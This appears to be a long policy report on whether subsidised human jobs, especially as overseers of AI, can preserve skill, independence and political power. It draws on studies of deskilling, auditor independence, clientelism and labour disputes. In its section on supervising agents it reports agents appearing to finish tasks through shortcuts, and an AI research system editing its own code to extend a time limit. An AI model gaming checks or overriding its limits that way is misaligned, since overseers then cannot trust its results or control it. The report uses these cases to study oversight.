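The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced this AI. They compared examinations that doctors did without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the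 change (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and an association between the AI's introduction and lower detection remained after the researchers controlled for other factors.

If AI caused the fall, three months of help was enough to reduce experienced doctors' detections by about a fifth. But the study did not assign examinations at random, and differences in patients or season could explain part of the change. The review found no other study that measured this loss of skill directly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, interpreted a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from long-term use of such systems. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials of the systems' benefits were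 promising, but that later studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on those benefits. The Polish result is a warning, but it does not provide an estimate of what will happen in other jobs.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much practice people would need to keep their skill. Suppose people learn only when they work on a case that the AI gets wrong, and forget a little whenever they leave a case to the AI. If π is the AI's failure rate, φ the rate of learning and γ the rate of forgetting, then the share of cases they have to work on themselves is

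γ / (φπ + γ).

As the AI improves, π falls and this share rises towards 100%. The paper's estimate for radiology is more than nine cases in ten, which would remove most of the reason to buy the AI.

The paper also covers the case where people learn something by checking a correct answer, which changes the result considerably. The table uses invented rates, with people learning from a failure ten times as fast as they forget.

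| AI failure rate | Share of cases if people learn only from failures | Share if a correct answer teaches a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 34% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% |

The share still rises as the AI improves. *The Institutional Window* proves that it must, unless people learn as much from correct answers as from failures. But in this example it never gets much above half. Nobody has measured how much people learn from confirming correct answers, so we can't use the model to work out how much practice is enough. It does suggest that a subsidy could usefully pay overseers to practise without the machine, and that employers would neglect such practice because it helps only when something goes wrong.

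### Supervising software agents

In most of these experiments, the AI gave one answer at a time. AI agents instead carry out long tasks by themselves. They write and run programs, edit files, search the web and make purchases. The overseer has to judge a series of actions, and the agent acts faster than anyone can read.

Many agents ask for permission before they do something risky. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users approve so many of these requests that they stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code must be correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing agents degrades the abilities that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from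 earlier forms of automation, but its conclusion fits what the colonoscopy and mammography studies found.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports less gloomy findings about users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. The figures don't measure whether they stepped in at the right moments.

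In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) explain why putting one person in the loop is not enough. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test AI agents on ordinary scientific tasks. An agent could appear to finish a task when it had taken a shortcut or used mismatched data, and someone who checked only the result would have missed this. Passi and Singh also cite an AI system for doing research, built by Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

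According to Passi and Singh, an overseer needs to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Being able to pause an agent doesn't help an overseer who can't tell when to do it. Passi and Singh want companies that build agents to make the agents' work easier to inspect, and organisations that use them to give overseers time, training and authority. They also recommend independent reviews after failures.

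*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of oversight among several layers of people. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct the AI's report on one patient, a developer might look for a decline in accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the system. These layers matter when the harm benefits the owner. Each refusal by the admissions system might look reasonable to the clerk who reviews it, since hospitals turn patients away for many reasons. Only someone who can compare thousands of refusals would see that the system was avoiding unprofitable patients. A handful of people with access to all the records could do more about this kind of harm than a large staff checking one case at a time.

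### When oversight protects the system from criticism

Ineffective oversight can be worse than none. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies require of them, for the reasons the experiments show, so the policies give a false sense of security. A government can adopt a flawed or unjust system on the grounds that a person has the final say, and when the system does harm, the blame falls on that person instead of the agency that bought it or the company that built it.

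Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for overseers who are better placed to take the blame for harm than to prevent it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that a computer system at the American health insurer Cigna flagged claims for rejection and company doctors signed the rejections in batches. Over two months, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and described the system as a way to speed up payment for routine tests. If the report is accurate, the doctors' review gave patients almost no protection, even though the doctors were qualified and had the authority to approve the claims.

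Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead. This is a demanding standard, and a strict version could block systems that make fewer mistakes than the officials they replace. But Green's objection applies strongly to subsidised oversight, because a government that had promised to keep millions of people employed as overseers would have a reason to call their work effective whether or not it was.

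### What helps a checker

Employers can plant errors of their own to give checkers a reason to stay attentive however rarely the AI fails. Suppose an employer plants a known mistake in 5% of items and pays the checker $40 for each one found. Each check then earns $2 on average, which covers the $2 of effort even if the AI never fails. For 1,000 items, the bonuses come to $2,000, plus the cost of preparing the tests. Yin and colleagues prove that such a scheme keeps effort above a chosen level at a limited cost, however accurate the AI becomes. In simulations, a version that also chose which items to check reached a given precision with about 80% less budget than other methods on survey data and about 70% less on protein data.

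The tests work only if checkers cannot recognise them without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's real past mistakes. Airport security services already do something similar by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see. Planted errors also counter people's tendency to miss things they rarely see, because checkers encounter errors more often. But the real errors remain just as rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer still spends at least $2,000 for each real mistake caught, which is worth it for a fatal dose of medicine but not for a mislabelled photograph. A public subsidy makes the most sense where a missed error would cost other people much more than it would cost the employer.

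Giving people authority over a decision also gives them a reason to study it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that can let either a person or an AI decide. The AI's choices may be closer to what the organisation wants, but a person who has no say has little reason to study the case. The organisation may therefore do better by leaving the decision to the person, or by using an AI that is unreliable enough for the person's effort to matter. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* summarises the argument for managers. By the same reasoning, an overseer whose objections are usually overruled will stop looking for problems. A train conductor's emergency brake is a good example of the authority an overseer needs, because the conductor can use it without the railroad's approval.

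The time available for each case limits what any checker can do. Nobody can read a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, even for a bonus. At four minutes an item, one full-time checker gets through about 30,000 items a year, and an AI system could produce that many in minutes. Employers will be tempted to raise checkers' quotas, particularly if the law requires a human check but does not say how long it should take.

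These measures help with errors that the employer wants to find. An employer that profits from an error will not plant tests to expose it, and can replace an overseer who objects too often. The best evidence on how to protect overseers from this pressure comes from a trial that did not involve AI.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visited each factory, measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who truthfully reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

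Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for new rules, and the others continued to hire their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

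Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (tiny particles of soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems during the trial, and they reported more honestly when the factory was not paying them. This is good evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, since the auditors' skill and character had not changed.

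In response, the factories cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. They had reason to, because the regulator, which could order a seriously polluting factory to close, now had reports it could believe. Gujarat made random assignment of auditors part of its official scheme in 2015.

The trial changed several things together, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses. Its task was also simpler than overseeing AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and get nearly the same answer, whereas two experts may honestly disagree about whether an AI system was right to refuse a patient. The auditors also knew the truth and hid it, while many overseers of AI would not notice the problem. The trial therefore provides strong evidence about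 overseers' independence but little evidence about how attentive they would be. The finding about independence should carry over fairly well to an automated economy, because an auditor's fear of losing a client does not depend on how the factory produces its goods.

A related experiment by the same four economists, including Nicholas Ryan, with the same regulator suggests that hiring more inspectors achieves little by itself. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they roughly doubled inspections at some Gujarat factories, choosing the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more often. The regulator's own inspectors had been concentrating on the factories they suspected most, and the researchers estimate that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. Random assignment was useful for deciding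 which auditor went to a factory, but inspectors did better when they could use their judgement about which factories to visit.

An ordinary wage subsidy for overseers would reproduce the old Gujarat system with public money. The firm would still choose the overseer, set the workload and decide whom to dismiss, while the state refunded part of the wage. To get the benefits of the trial, the state would have to pay overseers itself, decide where they worked, have other people repeat some of their checks and be willing to act on the findings. That need not cost more per overseer, but firms would resist it much more than a subsidy.

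### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed general duty of human oversight. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

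These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

The Act is strong on two of the conditions that help a checker, authority and knowledge. But it sets no minimum time per case and does not require planted errors or any other test of whether overseers notice mistakes. The organisation that profits from the system can employ the overseers, set their pay and dismiss them. The Act requires more than one person only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features. Two people must then generally confirm the match separately before anybody acts on it. This is weaker protection than it appears, because two checkers who both trust the machine may make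 the same mistake.

California's SB 947 (September 2026) would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and would require a human reviewer to investigate the case independently. That goes further than requiring a signature, because a reviewer who has to gather other evidence cannot simply repeat the system's conclusion. It also protects someone other than the employer. But the reviewer would still work for the employer, as the auditors in Gujarat worked for the factories, and a manager who wants a worker gone could choose a reviewer who is likely to agree.

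## Can subsidised workers still bargain, strike and vote freely?

Subsidised workers could feel pressure to agree with whoever funds their jobs, usually the government, just as a reviewer may feel pressure to agree with the manager who employs them.

Kulveit and colleagues see this as a weakness of any plan that relies on the state to make up for lost economic power. A government funded by taxes on AI companies already has less need of its citizens. If it also supports them with that money, it gains leverage over them, because it can threaten to stop paying. The economy then serves people only as long as the state chooses to make it.

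The argument applies to every public payment, including pensions. A payment gives the government more leverage when officials can easily take it away, and when they can take it from one person without taking it from others.

### Why politicians like to pay in jobs

Robinson and Verdier, in *The Political Economy of Clientelism*, ask why governments so often help people through public jobs when other forms of help would waste less. Clientelism is the exchange of personal benefits for political support. Neither side can trust the other, because a voter who takes cash before the election can still vote for someone else, and a politician who promises to pay after winning can break the promise.

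A job makes a deal between a politician and a voter more credible. The politician has some reason to keep paying, because the voter's work produces something. The voter has a reason to want the politician to win, because a rival might give the job to someone else. Politicians can also choose exactly who gets a job and can take it away.

A simplified version of the argument shows when this works. Suppose the job pays w a day and the worker could earn b elsewhere. The chance that the worker keeps the job is p if the incumbent wins and r if the rival wins. The worker's stake in the incumbent's victory is then

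(w − b)(p − r).

With a wage of 50, an alternative of 40, and chances of 90% and 10%, the stake is 8 a day. If AI takes over most other work and the alternative falls to 20, the stake triples to 24, although the politician has done nothing new. But if the law protects the job whoever wins, p equals r and the stake is zero, however good the job is.

In a related model, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2014) assume that people given a government job are more likely, but not certain, to vote for the incumbent, because they can take the job and still vote for another politician. A secret ballot ought to make that easy.

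### Public works in Hungarian villages

After 2010, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary made most social assistance conditional on joining a public works programme, and mayors had wide discretion over who got the jobs. To study how this affected voters, Isabela Mares and Lauren Young surveyed 1,860 people in 93 small communities in three fairly poor counties shortly after the 2014 election.

People may not admit to an interviewer that someone threatened them, so Mares and Young used a list experiment. They read a list of ordinary election-day events to a random half of the respondents and asked only how many had happened. The other half heard the same list plus one more item, a worry that a relative would lose a place on public works if the respondent "voted wrong". If the first group counts 1.00 events on average and the second 1.06, about 6% of people must have had that worry, but no individual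 has revealed whether they did.

They measured four practices in this way: threats about public works, threats from moneylenders, gifts in exchange for votes, and favours from the mayor's staff. Each had affected 5% to 7% of respondents. People who received welfare, public work or credit were 12.9 percentage points more likely than others to report the threat about public works.

The secret ballot gave voters only partial protection. Of those who voted, 96% believed that nobody could find out how they had voted, but anyone could see who had turned up. The threats fell mainly on people who already felt close to a party. Mayors and their allies apparently favoured supporters when handing out benefits, then used the fear of losing those benefits to get them to the polls. These findings are correlations. Mares and Young also chose places where they expected to find clientelism, so the national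 figures were probably lower.

According to Corvinus University, Balázs Reizer and co-authors found in a working paper that the distribution of Hungary's public works jobs suited the interests of Orbán's party, Fidesz, and that the programme won votes for Fidesz nationally and for mayors locally. They attribute the extra votes to the threat of losing the work. Szombati (2021), in *The Consolidation of Authoritarian Rule in Rural Hungary*, concluded from fieldwork in villages that the programme tied the "deserving poor" to their mayors. In *Votes of the Poor*, the watchdog groups Átlátszó, K-Monitor, Political Capital and Transparency International Hungary warned that public works made citizens dependent on local politicians, who did not depend on them in return.

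The pressure seems to have lasted. Fehér reports in *Dependency Is the System* that a documentary crew visited 14 of Hungary's 19 counties before the 2026 election and heard that some mayors gave public works jobs only to loyal voters. Fehér sits on the board of a group that campaigns for an unconditional basic income, so he has a reason to emphasise workfare's failings, but the testimony fits the earlier research.

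Orbán still lost the 2026 election. Fidesz's share of the vote fell from 54% to 36.7% on a turnout of 79%, according to D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), and the opposition Tisza party won a constitutional majority. Dependence on public jobs did not make the government impossible to remove. But even at its peak in the mid-2010s, the programme employed only about one Hungarian worker in twenty, and it was much smaller by 2026. Voters who did not depend on the mayors could therefore outvote those who did. Outvoting them would be much harder if a third of all workers needed a politician's goodwill to keep their jobs.

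### Citizens on the payroll in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies have employed most of their working citizens in public jobs for decades. Steffen Hertog, a political scientist who studies the region, describes these jobs as a main way rulers share oil income with their people.

Rulers have used public jobs to prevent unrest. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah promised about $130 billion of new spending, including 60,000 posts in the interior ministry, which runs the police. Saudi Arabia had few large protests, although we cannot tell how much of this was due to the spending and how much to fear of arrest. In Bahrain, where protests were very large, public bodies and private companies dismissed thousands of workers they accused of taking part. Many returned to work after unions abroad and the International Labour Organization objected.

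The jobs also constrain the rulers. In September 2016, after the oil price had fallen, the Saudi government cut public employees' allowances, then restored them seven months later. Officials said that the budget had improved, but the cuts had also been very unpopular. A government can dismiss one troublesome employee quite easily, but cutting everyone's pay gives millions of people the same grievance at once. A large public payroll may therefore be fairly safe even though each person on it is vulnerable.

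The power to defend one's own pay is narrow, and some public employees have more of it than others. In April 2016, Kuwaiti oil workers struck against a plan to change their pay. On the first day, the country's oil output fell from almost 3 million barrels a day to 1.1 million. The union called off the strike after three days, citing respect for the emir, but it had shown that its members could hurt the government. A strike by surplus ministry clerks would have done far less damage.

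### A strike the government could afford

The British miners' strike of 1984–85 set a government against the workers of an industry it subsidised. The state-owned National Coal Board was receiving more than £1 billion a year in public money, and most of its pits ran at a loss. In March 1984 it announced plans to close about 20 pits, which would eliminate some 20,000 jobs. Most of the country's roughly 180,000 miners went on strike.

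Miners had beaten governments before. A strike in 1972 caused power cuts and won a large pay rise. Another in early 1974 led Prime Minister Edward Heath to call an election, which he lost. In 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government withdrew planned pit closures when miners began to walk out, because it was not ready for a long strike.

The British government then prepared for a miners' strike by building up coal stocks. By March 1984 Britain had close to 50 million tonnes, about five months of normal use, much of it already at power stations. During the strike the electricity industry also burned far more oil than usual. Most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, partly because the National Union of Mineworkers had not held a national ballot. There were no power cuts that winter, and in March 1985 the strikers returned to work without an agreement.

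The subsidy weakened the miners. Suppose a pit spends £60 to dig a tonne of coal worth £45, and the government covers the difference. While stocks last, a strike at that pit saves the government £15 a tonne, just as in the earlier example of a subsidised worker whom AI can replace. The actual strike cost the government more than £2 billion, mostly because oil was so expensive. But the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, told Parliament that the money was a worthwhile investment. The government expected to recover it by closing pits that it would otherwise have had to subsidise for years.

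The subsidy cannot be the whole explanation, because the coal industry also relied on government help in the early 1970s, when the miners won. The main changes since then were the coal stocks and the split in the union. AI that could take over strikers' work immediately would be more useful to an employer than a coal stock, because it would never run out.

Workers in a subsidised industry also face a payer that can hold a strike against them for years. Britain had about 170 pits when the miners' strike began and fewer than 30 ten years later. The miners had been fighting to keep their jobs funded, and when they lost, the government could end that funding.

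### Higher wages from India's job guarantee

Evidence from India supports the opposite view, that a public job can free people from a more powerful local employer. Under the 2005 guarantee of up to 100 days' work a year, officials often stole wages or paid them late. The state of Andhra Pradesh reduced both problems by introducing payment cards that checked workers' fingerprints.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar persuaded the state to introduce the cards in a random order across 157 sub-districts, and reported the results in *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (2017). The sub-districts averaged more than 60,000 inhabitants, so the researchers could measure effects on whole local economies and not only on participants. The earnings of households registered for the programme rose by 14%, and poverty fell by 26%. Only 14% of the extra income came from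 the programme, and most of the rest came from private employers.

*How reforming India's workfare programme raised private sector earnings*, the researchers' summary in Ideas for India, reports that private wages rose by 10% in the programme's busiest period. Private employment among the registered households rose by 20%, although higher wages might be expected to reduce it.

The likely explanation is that large landowners had been holding wages down by hiring fewer people. Suppose a landowner employs ten workers at 100 rupees a day and would have to offer 110 to attract an eleventh. The other ten would then want 110 too, so the daily wage bill would rise from 1,000 to 1,210, and the eleventh worker would add 210. If that worker would produce only 150 rupees' worth a day, the landowner stops at ten. Now suppose a reliable public job pays 110. The landowner has to pay 110 to keep anyone,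 so an eleventh worker adds only 110 to the bill. That worker is now worth hiring, so employment rises along with wages.

The results fit this account. Workers became less willing to accept low pay, the return on land fell, and employment grew most in villages where a few people owned most of the land. Even workers who never used the guarantee gained bargaining power from it, because landowners knew they could use it.

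This is strong evidence, but it comes from an economy where landowners needed workers. If a machine could do the same work for 60 rupees, the landowner would hire nobody at either wage, and the guaranteed job would raise people's incomes without influencing any private employer. Results vary even where employers do need workers. Franklin and colleagues (2024) found that a public works programme in Addis Ababa raised private wages but drew people out of private work.

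A government can weaken workers' alternatives as well as provide them. Landowners strongly opposed the 2005 guarantee when it began. In July 2026 a new law replaced it. The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA* explains that the new law raises the entitlement to 125 days a year but suspends the work for 60 days during sowing and harvest, with the stated purpose of keeping labour available for farms. Workers therefore lose their alternative when landowners need them most. The suspension may not lower wages much, since the old programme was busiest in the slacker months.

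The central government now also sets each state's funding, which used to be based on the state's own estimate of how much work it needed. Most states have to pay 40% of the cost, and Bihar, Madhya Pradesh and Jharkhand have objected. *Centre releases VB G RAM G framework* (Nair, 2026) describes a decisive shift away from providing work on demand. The government's press office, PIB, defends the change on the grounds that money was disappearing, inspectors sometimes found no work where there should have been some, and few households completed the full 100 days. These problems were real, but 100 days of work on demand give workers more bargaining power than 125 days that depend on a budget set in Delhi.

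### Subsidised farmers with political power

Farmers in rich countries are the strongest evidence against the idea that subsidies make people powerless. Agriculture produces a little over 1% of the European Union's GDP but receives almost a third of the EU's budget. After farmers blocked roads with tractors across Europe in the winter of 2023–24, the European Commission withdrew a proposal to halve pesticide use and relaxed environmental conditions attached to farm payments.

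Farmers' influence does not shrink as the economy needs fewer of them. *Political Economy of Public Policies* (Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen, 2013) reviews research on agricultural policy around the world. Poor countries, where farmers are numerous, have tended to tax farming, while rich countries, where they are few, have tended to subsidise it.

Being few helps farmers because a small group with one shared interest is easier to organise and everyone else hardly notices the cost. If one person in 100 receives $20,000 a year, the other 99 pay about $200 each. If 50 in 100 receive it, the other 50 have to pay $20,000 each. Workers in a programme covering a large part of the workforce would have many more votes than farmers, but the programme would also meet much more resistance.

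Farmers have other advantages that subsidised employees would lack. Many own their land and machinery, so no employer can dismiss them. Their associations are older than many of the subsidies. Several countries give rural areas more seats than their population justifies, and the public sympathises with people who produce its food. Since the 2000s the EU has paid most of its farm support by the hectare, largely regardless of what the farm produces. The payments follow published rules, so an official who dislikes a farmer's politics cannot simply cancel them.

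Farmers used their influence to win subsidies, and the subsidies now help to keep enough of them in business to defend the payments. A subsidised group can therefore hold on to power for decades, but the farmers' example is much weaker evidence that a government could give power to an unorganised group by subsidising it. Farmers have also used their power mainly to protect farming, and a similar lobby of subsidised office workers might defend its payments fiercely without asking what the machines were doing.

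### Selling consent to the machines

Dockworkers on the US West Coast bargained over automation. In October 1960 their union, led by Harry Bridges, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the employers. For decades the union had enforced rules that slowed ship loading, such as limits on the weight of each sling load and minimum sizes for work gangs. The agreement let employers bring in machinery and drop many of these rules.

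In return, they paid about $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund for the workers. Fully registered dockworkers got a promise of no layoffs and a guaranteed minimum income if machines reduced their hours. A man with 25 years' service could retire at 65 with a lump sum of $7,920 on top of his pension. Casual and partially registered workers had much less protection.

The dockworkers had power before they had protected jobs. They won it in 1934, when they closed the ports of the whole coast for almost three months. An arbitration award then gave the union effective control over hiring by letting it choose the dispatcher at the hall where men got work. Bridges could trade his members' consent for protected jobs in 1960 because employers knew what a refusal would cost them. People whom a government pays to stay in their posts have no such bargaining power.

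Unlike New York's newspaper printers, who also traded control of technology for job security, the dockworkers kept their power after the deal. Containers made each dockworker far more productive, but ships still could not be unloaded without them. In 1971 they struck again for a total of 134 days, partly over who would handle containers. In 2023 they won a 32% pay rise over six years, although several terminals were using automated equipment by then. The East Coast union instead kept full automation out in its latest contract. Both unions can bargain over machines only because the ports still need people.

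### Seats on the board

Some countries give workers a say in company decisions without their having to strike. Germany reserves seats for them on the supervisory boards of larger companies, which appoint the managers and oversee major decisions. If these seats give workers real influence, the law could preserve that influence even if AI made the workers cheap to replace.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) tested the effect of giving workers seats on company boards. Until August 1994, even small German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats. A reform then removed the requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but existing ones still had to comply. The researchers compared corporations founded shortly before the reform with those founded shortly after it. They also checked that no similar gap appeared among limited liability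 companies, which the reform did not affect.

Companies with worker directors invested more, though critics had feared they would invest less, and capital's share of their income rose. But having worker directors did not raise wages or lead companies to share more of their profits with workers. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021) found similar results in Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Productivity rose slightly, and pay and job quality improved a little at most.

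Worker directors with a third of the votes can be outvoted, so these results provide little evidence about what a majority or a veto would do. Even in Germany's largest companies, where workers hold half of the seats, shareholders can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break a tie. Wages are also an incomplete measure of influence, because worker directors may learn of plans early or talk managers out of a bad one.

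Subsidised jobs could help workers keep their right to board seats, which in Germany depends on the number of employees. If a company with 600 employees automated most of its work and kept 50, its workers would lose their right to a third of the seats. A subsidy that kept the other 550 in their posts would preserve that right, even if AI could do all their work. This is a modest argument for the subsidy, because the law could also attach such rights to something other than headcount.

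### Rights, organisation and the cost of stopping

Free voting depends most on whether people receive their income as a right or as a favour. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022) tested this in dry north-eastern Brazil, where families often ask politicians for water and other help. The researchers arranged for randomly chosen households to receive a cistern that collects rainwater. These households then asked politicians for fewer private favours, and incumbent mayors received fewer votes. A cistern is harder for a mayor to withdraw than water deliveries by truck. Fehér cites similar research by Frey, which found that expanding Bolsa Família, Brazil's national cash benefit, made local elections more competitive.

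A subsidised worker's freedom depends partly on who decides whether they keep the job. If a mayor or a manager decides, the job carries the risks seen in Hungary. If the law entitles anyone who meets published conditions to keep the job, and a court will enforce that, no politician can quietly threaten one worker with losing it. Parliament can still repeal the law, as India's did, but it has to do so in public and for everyone at once.

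Rights also need somebody to enforce them. Few Indian workers ever received all of the 100 days of work the law clearly guaranteed them. An organisation funded by its members' dues can take such cases to court and call a strike, but both will be harder for one that depends on the same budget as the jobs. Saudi Arabia bans trade unions, and its public employees have made the government nervous but have not been able to negotiate with it.

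Legal rights and a union can protect a worker's vote and income, but the British miners had a powerful union and still lost when the power stations could manage without them. Being difficult to replace is the hardest condition for subsidised workers to meet, because their employers usually have a cheaper replacement ready. The exception is work that the law forbids a machine to do alone, as with train crews.

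Pit deputies in the coal industry had this kind of protection in 1984. They were supervisors who inspected the mines for gas and other dangers, and by law nobody could dig coal without them. Their union had perhaps a tenth as many members as the miners'. In September, 82% of those who voted backed a strike, which would have closed even the Nottinghamshire pits. The Coal Board settled with them in October, before the strike began, by promising an independent review of disputed closures, which the miners had not won in seven months. But the review was only advisory, and in 1986 the board closed Bates colliery in Northumberland although the reviewer had recommended keeping it open.

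## Could the policy survive competition and budget cuts?

A programme that pays people to do what AI does more cheaply would face pressure every year from competitors abroad and finance ministers at home. Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a measure sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it. Countries that forgo the benefits of AI may also fall behind those that don't, so the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. Both arguments are plausible, but they apply to some jobs much more than others.

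### Getting round the rules

A firm that secretly uses AI where the law requires a person saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. If the wage is $30 an hour and inspectors catch one evader in ten, the penalty has to be at least ten times that saving to deter evasion. That is $250 for each missing hour when AI costs $5 an hour, and $295 when it costs $0.50. A determined government could raise the penalty by that much as AI gets cheaper.

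It matters more whether an inspector can detect violations. Anyone can count the people in a locomotive cab, which helps explain why American railroads kept firemen on diesel locomotives for decades at great expense. It is much harder to tell whether a loan officer considered an application or just approved what the AI recommended. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand authority to AI whatever the letter or spirit of the law, and a bank could easily obey the letter by employing a loan officer who approves whatever the AI recommends.

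Firms can also campaign for repeal. A rule that protects 10 million jobs puts $500 billion a year at stake, so they could spend a great deal on lobbying and still profit.

### Competing with firms that need no staff

In the earlier example, a quota makes people do 20 of every 100 hours of work at $30 an hour, while AI does the rest at $5. If a client's accounts take 100 hours, the firm pays $1,000 to do them, and a rival in a country without the quota pays $500. The table shows each firm's cost of serving the client under different policies in the first firm's country.

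| Policy at home | Home firm, client at home | Foreign firm, client at home | Home firm, client abroad | Foreign firm, client abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No staffing rule | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Staffing rule only | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Rule and a $500 border charge | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Rule and a $500 subsidy | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

With the rule alone, the home firm either loses its clients or loses $500 on each. A border charge protects the firm's domestic sales but not its exports. The charge also doubles the price of accounting for every business in the country, including manufacturers that compete abroad. Accounts delivered over the internet don't pass through customs, so the government would have to rely on clients to report what they bought from foreign firms.

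A subsidy that covers the whole gap lets the home firm compete in both markets at taxpayers' expense, but the government no longer controls how large the subsidy is. If the price of AI falls to $0.50 an hour everywhere, the foreign firm's cost drops to $50 and the home firm's to $640, so the subsidy has to rise from $500 to $590.

Many jobs, such as nursing, child care, cooking, building repairs, policing and local transport, do not face this problem because the work has to happen where the customer is. A foreign company that runs a nursing home has to follow the same staffing rules as a local one. Parts of the work, such as a hospital's billing, can still move abroad, and a sheltered industry such as rail freight passes its high costs on to exporters. Factories can move too, though this takes years.

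Accounting, programming, translation, customer support and insurance claims are among the jobs most exposed to AI. Companies can also move them to almost any country, since work that a person can send to an AI system through a screen can usually be sent abroad the same way. Staffing rules would therefore be weakest in the jobs where workers needed them first. They would be more effective in hospitals and kitchens, where robots would have to be in the country to do the work.

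Whether a whole country would fall behind depends on how much output it gives up. Paying clerks to process files that AI could process is expensive for taxpayers, but it hardly reduces output if the clerks would otherwise be idle. Making AI wait for people can reduce it more. If a system can decide 1,000 cases an hour and the law requires a four-minute human check of each, the firm needs 67 people checking at once or has to slow the system down. Competition may therefore put more pressure on jobs that give people control over machines than on make-work.

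Whether the loss compounds also matters. A rule that lowers a country's output by 2% once leaves it 2% behind, but one that cuts annual growth from 5% to 3% leaves the economy about a third smaller after 20 years than it would have been. Staffing rules for nursing homes probably cause a one-time loss, while rules that slow research could reduce growth. Kulveit and colleagues are right that international agreement would make such measures more durable, but a country could protect many local jobs without it.

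### Paying for jobs when wages shrink

The money for subsidised wages cannot come from taxing those same wages, because the state gets back only part of what it pays out. Other workers' taxes could cover the rest at first, but that source shrinks as AI takes over more work. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

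maximum = L / (1 + εL),

where L is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable labour income responds to tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when labour receives 60% of income, but less than 10% of GDP when labour receives 10%.

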